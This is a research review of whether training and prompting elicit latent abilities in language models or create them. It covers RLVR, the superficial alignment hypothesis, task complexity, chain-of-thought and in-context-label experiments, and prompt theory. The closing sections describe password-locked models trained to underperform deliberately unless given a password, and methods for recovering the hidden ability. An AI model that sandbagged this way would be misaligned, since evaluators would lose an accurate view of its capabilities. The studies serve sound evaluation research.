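Li and Liu fit fine-tuning on examples into the same scheme by setting the reward for an answer to β ln(p_demo(y)/p₀(y)), where p_demo is the distribution of the example answers. The best q is then exactly p_demo. They conclude that the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning does not settle whether training creates a capability. For instance, fine-tuning on attempts selected by a verifier can teach a model the rare successes that reinforcement learning would have found. But any distribution is a reweighting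 of any other that gives every string some probability, so a finding that training reweighted the base model is informative only if it includes how much the probabilities changed.

### Exact zeros and practical reach

Language models almost never give a string a probability of exactly zero. They compute the probability of each next token with softmax, which takes the exponential of the token's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for the whole vocabulary. Exponentials are positive, so every token has some probability, and so does every string. Even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that draws tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, gives any particular 100-token proof a probability of about 10^-470. Reinforcement learning can reach only strings to which the base model gives some probability, but that includes every string. Some sampling rules create exact zeros by discarding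 unlikely tokens, but a tester can restore those tokens by changing the rule.

The penalty may not rule out much either. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) set β to 0.001 when training on hard mathematics problems and used no penalty on easier ones. In the formula for the ideal solution, a β of 0.001 multiplies the weight of a correct answer by exp(1000), or about 10^434, so that solution would almost always be correct even where the base model almost never was. But training can reach that solution only if it finds correct answers to reward. The runs on hard problems sampled eight attempts at a problem at a time. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of being right, all eight fail more than 99% of the time, and those attempts give no information about how to solve that problem.

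This is why Li and Liu instead use accessible support, which is defined for a finite budget. Some behaviours within it appear in ordinary sampling, and others appear only when a tester samples many times. Behaviours that require a chain of unlikely steps lie at its edge, because the model almost never completes the whole chain unless something preserves good partial work, such as a search procedure, a tool or a reward for single steps. For behaviours beyond that edge, the base model has nothing to build on and needs new information.

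Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each right one time in 100. It will produce a complete solution about once in 10 billion attempts. If a checker confirms each step before the model goes on, the model needs about 100 attempts per step, or 500 in all. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether the model can find the solution depends on the tools the tester allows as well as the number of attempts.

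Li and Liu do not say who should set the budget, and they write that accessible support has no unique estimator. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with probability p, a tester needs about 3/p attempts, or 3,000 for p = 0.001 and three million for p = 0.000001. Someone chatting with a model makes one attempt, while someone who can check answers automatically might make millions of attempts. Researchers who estimate reach by pass@k set the budget when they choose k.

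The training run offers at least two possible budgets, the number of attempts at each problem and the number in the whole run. For their easier problems, Morris and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics word problems, going through it three times with four attempts per problem. The model therefore made 12 attempts at each problem and about 90,000 in total. If a base model solved each problem with probability 0.001, it would have roughly a 1% chance of solving any given one in 12 attempts, so nearly every problem would be out of reach under the smaller budget. Over 90,000 attempts it would succeed about 90 times, and training on those successes could make later attempts at other problems more likely to succeed. Li and Liu's definition does not specify which budget to use, though the smaller one suggests that training created the capability and the larger one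 suggests that training elicited it.

Probability is also a poor measure of how much a trainer has to supply. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.1% to 96% on one question produces a divergence of about 9 bits. Over 1,000 questions the divergences add up to about 9,000 bits, yet a single sentence asking for boxed answers might have caused all of them. The information formalism measures the information in that sentence rather than the sum of the divergences.

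### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training adds little information began as an informal claim about style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that if this is true, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

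"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, mostly taken from question-and-answer sites and how-to articles and chosen for a consistent, helpful style. Crowd workers compared its replies to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated its replies as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and tended to prefer them to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the training data greatly improved its conversation. But the test consisted largely of open requests for things like advice and stories, and the graders chose the reply they preferred. The results therefore show that 1,000 examples can make a strong base model pleasant to consult, but not that they bring out all its abilities.

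Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from three families on tasks with definite answers. As they increased the number of examples, up to 10,000, accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power of that number. They also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one on the 1,000 general examples of Zhou and colleagues and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the general version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their replies to the same questions using the preference prompt of Zhou and colleagues, it chose the general version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. The two grading methods ranked the models in opposite orders, so the original evidence for the hypothesis may depend a good deal on grading by preference.

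Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers. After about 100 examples, more training did little to reduce formatting errors, but reasoning errors continued to fall. They take this as a sign that post-training improves reasoning. The counts don't show whether the model gained new reasoning skill or applied existing skill more reliably, and they allow for both. On the claim about knowledge, they collected 100 news events from after the model's pretraining ended and found that suitable post-training made the model much better at taking in such facts and using them to answer questions.

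The Interconnects essay rejects the word "superficial" for similar reasons. According to the essay, a few thousand examples can raise scores on a narrow set of chat evaluations, but the gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems, by contrast, can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on a range of reasoning tests. The essay still counts reinforcement learning as the best evidence for elicitation. Training on a few thousand problems produced better results in mathematics than training on millions of worked examples had, which makes sense if the model already had most of what it needed.

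Both critics read the hypothesis as a claim that a little training gets nearly all the performance available. Its defenders can say they meant only that a little training gets good performance. The original wording doesn't specify how much training counts as a little, or what performance counts as good.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make both amounts explicit. They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function S(x, y) that gives a mark to output y for input x. A program's score on the task is its average mark. The complexity of the task at target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

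C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity, except that the program can use a model's weights θ without counting them toward its length. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school word problems would have to include everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation, but with a good model it might need only a line of instructions. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task at that score. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that require a long program without a model require only a short program with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "short", so they report how the score changes with program length.

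No procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program in every case, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. The paper uses three kinds of program. Some contain a prompt. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering the questions. The rest contain the values of an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Text counts at its compressed length, and the model itself is used to compress it, so text that the model predicts well adds little. Standard software libraries and computation don't count toward the length, so a short program may have taken a lot of computation to find.

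With an empty prompt, SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3 scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. All three were checkpoints from the end of their first stage of pretraining.

| Model and task | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
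| Olmo3-7B, English to French | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 68.5% | about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) |

IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as writing only in lowercase. In general, prompts gave the shortest programs, small training sets gave medium-length ones, and adapters gave the longest. These results partly reconcile the two sides. Olmo3-32B needs very few bits to reach 72% on GSM8K, as the hypothesis predicts. The next six points take over 250 times as many bits, and even the largest programs did not improve much on that. This fits the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues that training can add more than a few examples provide.

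Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared the same models before and after post-training. The best GSM8K score they could get from SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Program lengths changed far more. They needed a program of about 5 million bits to get the best GSM8K score from pretrained Olmo3-7B, but programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained version's score. By this measure, post-training mostly reduced the amount of information a user must supply for GSM8K, by several hundred kilobytes.

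That saving may overstate what general post-training does. The developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so the weights could already hold some of the information the program would otherwise have to supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point this out and ran two further tasks to separate the effects, but the program lengths they quote for the collapse come from GSM8K and IFEval.

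The lengths are also only upper limits, and some are probably very loose. On GSM8K, SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of 5 × 10^10 bits, about the size of a full new set of weights. Those weights came from training on a dataset of about 3 × 10^7 bits. In principle, a program that contained the dataset and repeated the training would reach the same score and be less than a thousandth as long.

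Researchers also cannot yet measure how long a program would have to be without a model. For school mathematics it would almost certainly be enormous, but the estimate of what the model contributes rests on that judgement.

### Training a handful of parameters

The number of parameters that training is allowed to change is another rough measure of the information it adds. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap. Across several kinds of task and model, the study found that recovery follows a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off.

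Morris and colleagues trained even fewer numbers, using reinforcement learning. They kept a model's weights frozen and added a correction made from fixed random matrices and the main directions of the model's own weight matrices. Training set only the size of each part of the correction, so each trained number shifts many weights at once in a fixed pattern. Training 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%.

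The size of that gain depends on the starting point. In another of the paper's comparisons, which used harder training problems, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from an earlier study. Training 13 parameters raises this to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The average over six mathematics tests is more persuasive. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% after training 13 parameters and to 53.2% after training 196, compared with 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion.

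Morris and colleagues got better results from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning on worked solutions. With 13 trained parameters, the model scored 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning and 83% after fine-tuning. With 120, it scored 95% and 84%. They suggest that a worked solution contains many details of wording that are irrelevant to the task, and that the model has to learn these along with what matters. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit of information per attempt, but that information is relevant to the task.

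These starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results concern only the last stage of post-training and cannot show that 26 bytes would turn a base model into a reasoner. The results also varied by model family, with Qwen models needing roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance. Llama hardly improved when fewer than five parameters were trained. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, a small update would still bring out something already in the weights, but part of it might be remembered problems rather than general mathematical skill.

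### What so few bits can contain

The 4,358-bit program contains even less information about mathematics than its length suggests, because most of it is code that loads the model and runs the questions. That code takes 2,832 bits in programs that train on examples and 3,704 bits in programs that use a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say which kind this program was, but it cannot be an adapter program, because the code alone for those is longer than 4,358 bits. The program therefore contains either about 1,530 bits of training examples or about 650 bits of prompt.

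A few hundred bits are too few to teach a model arithmetic, or even to list the answers to the test's more than 1,300 questions, so the ability to solve these problems must have come almost entirely from the weights. This is some of the best evidence for the weak form of the latent-capacity account, and it is hard to see how a defender of the measurement account could attribute it to the grader.

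But this doesn't show that the model became much better at mathematics. Worked examples get the model to write out its steps, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. They also get it to put the final number where the grader will look and to stop after one problem, which can raise the score without improving the mathematics. A base model with an empty prompt may fail at any of these, and the program is the same length whichever failure it corrects.

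Morris and colleagues mention a similar theory as one possible explanation of their own result, in which the knowledge is already in the model and only the style has to change, perhaps towards longer outputs. The improvement is real if longer outputs let the model work more carefully, but not if the change mainly helps the grader find the answer. Telling these apart requires grading the same outputs by different rules.

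Getting a model to follow format rules can take more information than getting it to solve problems, though. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about five times as many bits to get the best out of pretrained Olmo3-7B on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules of presentation, as they did on GSM8K. One fixed format is easy to specify, but following whatever format a user asks for is a skill in itself.

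Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure meant to separate elicitation from teaching. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records how many bits it needs to encode the correct answer. It needs one bit if it gives that answer a probability of one half, and more if the probability is lower. The researcher adds up the bits for all n training examples, then subtracts n times the average number the finished model needs on new examples. The result, called excess description length, is the amount of generally useful information the model has taken from the data.

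Suppose a model starts at 5 bits per answer and finishes at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. If it needs 5 bits for each of the first ten examples and 1 bit for each one after that, the bits above its final level total 40. If it improves steadily over all 1,000, they total about 2,000. The first pattern suggests that the examples showed the model which of its existing abilities to use, and the second that it had to learn something. Training on random answers gives a total near zero, however long it continues, because nothing in them helps with new examples. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports results consistent with this: in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

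Learning the answer format can produce the same early drop. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. One example shows the model which kind the tester wants, so it improves sharply at once, and someone looking only at the total could mistake this for the release of a hidden arithmetic skill. They therefore advise counting only the bits for the answer itself, such as "57", and leaving out those for the box around it. This should help when an answer has a clear boundary, but it is harder to apply when the format includes how the model sets out its reasoning. The measure also needs a set of correct answers to train on, so it doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. It depends on the training method too, since the same model and data can give different totals at different learning rates.

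### The grader in the definition

Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the scoring function S in their definition of a task, so changing the grader changes the task and possibly its complexity, even if the questions and the weights stay the same. For the base model that writes "fifty-seven", a program that passes on the question and returns the reply is enough if the grader accepts a number in any form. If the grader accepts only a boxed number, the program also needs an instruction to box the answer. The model multiplies equally well in both cases, but the conditional complexity differs by the length of that instruction.

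The same description fits the reversal that Raghavendra and colleagues found on GSM8K. Answering the questions so that GPT-4o prefers the reply and answering them so that the number is right are two tasks, and 1,000 general examples improve performance on one much more than on the other. A defender of latent capacity who adopts this definition can no longer say that a capability belongs to the model alone, because the claim has to name a grader, a target score and a length.

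Under this definition, capability still depends on the model as well as the grader. Once the task, the target and the programming language are fixed, the length of the shortest program depends only on the weights. That length can also distinguish between models with similar scores. With an empty prompt, the weakest pretrained model got 2.6% on GSM8K. An untrained, randomly initialised copy of Olmo3-7B got at most 1.1% with any program the researchers tried, whereas every pretrained model could reach at least 58% with some program. A defender of the strong measurement account cannot describe that difference until someone has written the program and run it.

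## Prompting experiments and capabilities hidden on purpose

Prompts were the shortest programs in the work on task complexity, and they also provide some of the earliest evidence that models can do more than their first scores suggest. In a prompting experiment, the tester changes the input without changing the weights and compares the scores. It is hard to separate what the model contributed from what the new text added.

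### Asking for the steps

In the best-known experiment, from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then gave it the question and its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program took the first number in the model's reply. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The accuracy of PaLM, a base model from Google with 540 billion parameters, rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

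Solved examples helped much less when they left out the steps. text-davinci-002 scored 33.8% on MultiArith with eight examples that gave only answers, and 93.0% with eight that included the steps.

Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 different openings on MultiArith, including these:

| Text at the start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
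| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| (nothing) | 17.7% |

Reynolds and McDonell had used the second of these wordings a year earlier without measuring its effect.

None of the openings contains any arithmetic, and asking for steps did little for small models, so the words themselves can't be supplying the ability. They get the model to write down intermediate results, which it can then use to predict the next step. A model that answers at once has to get the whole calculation right in its first few tokens.

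This is good evidence for the weak latent-capacity account, but it doesn't show when text-davinci-002 acquired the ability. Little was public about its training data, so its post-training could have included worked solutions. PaLM had no post-training, so its improvement must have come from pretraining.

Another comparison in the paper shows how much the final phrase can matter. Kojima and colleagues repeated the tests with the plainer "The answer is" instead of the phrase they had fitted to each answer format.

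| Test | Fitted phrase, without and with steps | "The answer is", without and with steps |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7%, 78.7% | 22.7%, 79.3% |
| Coin Flip | 12.8%, 91.4% | 53.8%, 87.8% |
| StrategyQA | 12.7%, 54.8% | 54.3%, 52.3% |

In Coin Flip, the model must say whether a coin still shows heads after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Guessing would get about half the answers right on either test, so scores near 12% suggest that many replies were in a form the program couldn't read. On StrategyQA, asking for steps appears to raise the score by 42 points with one phrase and lower it by 2 with the other. The gain on MultiArith is large with both phrases, so it mostly reflects better problem solving.

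On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, asking the model for steps lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. In one case, the model reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room, which is in a house, so it chose "house". The answer key had "child's room". Kojima and colleagues think the prompt brought out better reasoning that the score didn't reflect. That may be true of some answers, but their evidence comes from reading sampled outputs, and someone who answers "house" has still missed the point of the question.

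### What a model takes from examples

If examples in a prompt only help a model find a task it already knows, wrong answers in those examples should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and two methods of reading off each model's answer. A typical prompt held 16 examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

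Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to lay them out. Kojima and colleagues saw a similar pattern with worked examples. Examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, raised text-davinci-002 from 22.4% to 31.9% on AQUA-RAT, a multiple-choice mathematics test. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, they raised it only to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% for examples of the right kind of problem.

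Later work showed that the labels do affect larger models' answers. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that every positive review was labeled "negative", and graded the answers by the true labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its usual score, while one that followed them perfectly would get nearly everything wrong. text-davinci-002's average accuracy across the tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' scores hardly changed, and those of the original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels also usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse in cases where they had beaten guessing with correct labels.

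Part of the conflict in the evidence arises because random labels and reversed labels test different things. When there are two possible labels, about half of the randomly assigned ones are correct, so the examples don't favour any rule over the one the model learned in pretraining, whereas reversed labels all favour the opposite rule. Min and colleagues also tried examples with only wrong labels, and one of their models, GPT-J, lost nearly 10% in classification but still did better than with no examples.

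Lu and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words, so that "foo" stood for negative and "bar" for positive. Large models lost little accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest PaLM model did clearly better than guessing; the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions did not. With these substituted labels, the model still has to distinguish the two kinds of text by itself, and the prompt only names them. But large enough models could also learn to sort items by a numerical rule that existed only in the examples. In that case the prompt elicited the model's existing ability to learn rules from examples, but it taught the particular rule.

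Training can change how much a model relies on the examples in its prompt. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on instructions, was better than PaLM at learning the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. When the labels were reversed, its accuracy, scored against the original labels, never fell below chance, while PaLM's fell as low as 31% because it followed the reversed labels more often. Testing only with reversed labels would suggest that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to learn from a prompt, while testing only with meaningless labels would suggest that the ability had improved.

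### Layout, and prompts for newer models

Changes that carry no information about the task can be just as disruptive. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied the layout of prompts with solved examples without changing their meaning. The largest accuracy gap they found between layouts was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Typical gaps were smaller, but the sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning.

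They also found that how well a layout works for one model only weakly predicts how well it works for another. Using the same layout for every model therefore doesn't make a comparison fair, since it may happen to suit one of them. A defender of latent capacity can search for each model's best layout, but then has to search equally hard for every model. Under the measurement account, one can report the spread of scores across layouts without choosing a layout.

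In 2022, step-by-step prompts worked only on very large models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the necessary size has been shrinking as developers fine-tune models to write out their reasoning, and small models can learn to do this from the outputs of large ones. Models trained to reason now do it without being asked, so step-by-step prompts should make less difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly found that post-training reduced the amount of information a user had to supply.

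Prompts that ask for reasoning can still produce large gains, but recent results are mixed. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested 13 models on spatial reasoning at several levels, with and without such a prompt. At one level, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. GPT-4o and Gemini also did worse with the prompt at the higher levels, and most of the models with public weights lost between 14 and 27 points at the last level.

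Much of the loss at that last level came from formatting. The test required answers in JSON, a strict data format, and 11 of the 13 models produced valid JSON less often when they reasoned first. Mistral-7B's share of valid answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. The paper suggests that the reasoning used up tokens the models needed for the answer, and it attributes each change in score to the combination of model and prompt rather than to the model's capacity. That reading is sensible for the last level, but DeepSeek's gain is harder to explain by format, because its share of valid answers rose by only 5.2 points.

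There is less evidence about models trained specifically to reason. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites work in which asking such a model to think step by step lowered its accuracy on tasks from cognitive psychology, and suggests that the extra steps may make it "overthink". The guide still recommends telling these models to "think hard", because its writers got more consistent results that way than by letting the model decide how long to think. If both findings hold up, a prompt can still change how much a model reasons, but more reasoning no longer reliably improves its answers.

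### What a prompt can do in theory

Whether prompts can only bring out what a model knows is partly a mathematical question. Most language models are transformers, which process text through layers that contain a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, attention gives the available positions weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information stored there. If position i gives position j a score s_ij, the weight is

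A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir).

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when someone adds a prefix. They studied prefix-tuning, which inserts freely chosen vectors before the text at every layer. Anything an ordinary prompt before the text can do, such a prefix can do as well, so its limits also apply to ordinary prompts. A prefix at position 0 adds one term, exp(s_i0), to the sum in the denominator and leaves the numerators alone. The new weights are therefore

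A′_ij = A_ij (1 − A′_i0).

Suppose a position gives three words attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the prefix takes half the total weight, the words keep 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix can mix in a vector of its own, but it can't change the layer's relative attention to the words, as changing the model's parameters can.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov and colleagues pretrained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning did not, because the model kept attending to the smallest numbers first. They concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining, but may be unable to teach a task that needs new patterns of attention. They said in an earlier abstract that these methods were "strictly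 less expressive" than full fine-tuning, and later changed "strictly" to "potentially".

The weaker word is more accurate because the derivation holds only for one layer whose input from the text stays the same. After the first layer, the prefix has already changed the vectors that represent the text, so later layers may well distribute their attention differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured larger changes in attention as prefixes got longer, and disputes that fixed attention is why prefix-tuning performs badly.

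Other theorems support the opposite conclusion. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* proves that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a finite transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. These results don't contradict the sorting example, because they show that suitable weights exist, not that pretraining produces them. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that the approximation results leave open the case of discrete functions, which include functions from text to text. Prompt tuning can also fail when the weights are fixed. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two examples that share a token and that a single-layer transformer cannot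 both learn from vectors added to its input.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed pretraining altogether. They took a one-layer transformer with random weights and showed that the right vectors before the input make it approximate any function in a broad class. The method starts from known values of the function, y₁ to y_n at the points x₁ to x_n, and estimates its value at a new point x by a weighted average:

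f(x) ≈ Σ_i y_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²) / Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²).

Points near x count for more, and h determines how quickly influence falls off with distance. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights, so it can compute this formula if it has the right scores. Expanding ‖x − x_i‖² gives a term that depends only on x, which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The rest changes linearly with x, as an attention score does here. Hsu and Lai could therefore solve a set of linear equations for each known point to find a prompt vector that produces the right score and carries the value y_i.

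With this method, an untrained network could estimate 23 + 34 by averaging the answers that the prompt gives for nearby sums. This would be an extreme case of a prompt supplying the answer instead of bringing out an ability.

A prompt made of ordinary text is more limited. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, a one-token prompt can select at most ten behaviours, but there are 10 billion ways to assign a one-token reply to each one-token question. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on text prompts of practical length. It shows that, for some sets of questions, no fixed model can be prompted to give every possible set of answers. If a model can't solve a long task alone, a prompt much shorter than the task will usually not be enough. A prompt much longer than the task tends to outweigh the questions, so the model gives the same reply to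 all questions with the same length and last token.

The 61-point gain on MultiArith need not contradict the result on short prompts, which holds only with high probability. School arithmetic is also not a typical task for a language model. Human writing contains many worked solutions, so the model had probably already learned most of what it needed during pretraining.

Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. A tester who fails to find a good prompt therefore can't conclude that there isn't one. A prompt's performance on a set of questions carries over to new ones only if the set is large compared with the prompt's length. A 500-token prompt tuned on 20 questions may do little more than fit those questions.

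### Where a prompt starts to teach

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe prompting as giving evidence to a predictor that has learned the range of tasks in its pretraining data. If half the sequences in that data came from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads, ten heads in the prompt would shift almost all of the model's probability to the second coin. Such evidence can select a task but can't extend what pretraining covered, and the researchers argue that overcoming some limits of prompting requires changing the weights.

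In practice, prompts often both reveal a capability and provide part of it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if it shows that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not. They don't specify how many dictionary entries a reasonable prompt could include.

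One way to test whether a prompt draws out an ability or supplies it is to give the prompt to a much weaker model. Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step" did little for small models, so most of what it brought out must have already been in the large ones. By contrast, a dictionary would help almost any model that can look up a word, and Hsu and Lai's vectors work even on a network that has learned nothing. But a prompt that helps only a strong model may still teach it something new, as an explanation of an invented numeral system might.

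### Abilities behind a password

In ordinary prompting experiments, nobody knows in advance what the model can do, so nobody can tell how much of its ability a good prompt leaves unused. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt included a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A tester without the password sees a weak model, but the researchers can measure the hidden ability by adding the password. They then tried to recover that ability through further training without the password.

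The researchers first trained the weaker model on good answers, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the tasks. The locked models therefore imitated real but poor attempts, so most of the difference in score should come from whether the answers were right, and little from refusal or format.

The four main tasks were writing programs, solving problems from the mathematics test MATH, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program.

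The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Examples from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such a test. Even good examples did not fully restore performance at explaining faulty code, perhaps because the model could not imitate the reference explanations well. When the researchers instead used answers from the model that had supplied the hidden ability, performance recovered almost completely.

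Training on examples from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on one task could restore performance on another. This worked even when each area had its own password, although the models with several passwords were less thoroughly locked to begin with.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the all-or-nothing reward usual in RLVR. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 answers in all. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well on MATH, where the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few successes to reward. When the lock made the model produce random tokens, there were no successes to reward.

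The MATH result matters for the dispute about RLVR because training largely failed to bring out an ability that was certainly in the weights, even though the reward was accurate. When reinforcement learning doesn't raise a score, the model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but never have produced a success during training. Measuring accessible support by sampling without the password doesn't distinguish these two cases either.

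*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., ICML 2025) tested more ways of recovering an ability. It compared ordinary password-locked models with models locked by a method designed to be harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds, but activation steering, which changes the model's internal state as it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models with the harder lock. Combining methods seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible.

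Both studies show that a model can score low under ordinary prompts and still be able to do the task. A defender of the strong measurement account can again say that these are two different capabilities. But someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know that a single example may turn the weaker performance into the stronger one, and the score without the password doesn't show this.

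### Hidden and undeveloped abilities

Researchers put the hidden abilities into these models, so the experiments don't measure how often ordinary failures conceal an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues list reasons why hidden abilities may be harder to elicit when they occur naturally. In most of their experiments, they trained the model to perform the task well, either before or while locking it, so the good answers may have been unusually easy to reactivate. The weak model had learned from good answers, which gave reinforcement learning occasional successes to reinforce. A password is also a very simple condition, while a real model's performance may depend on its context in complicated ways.

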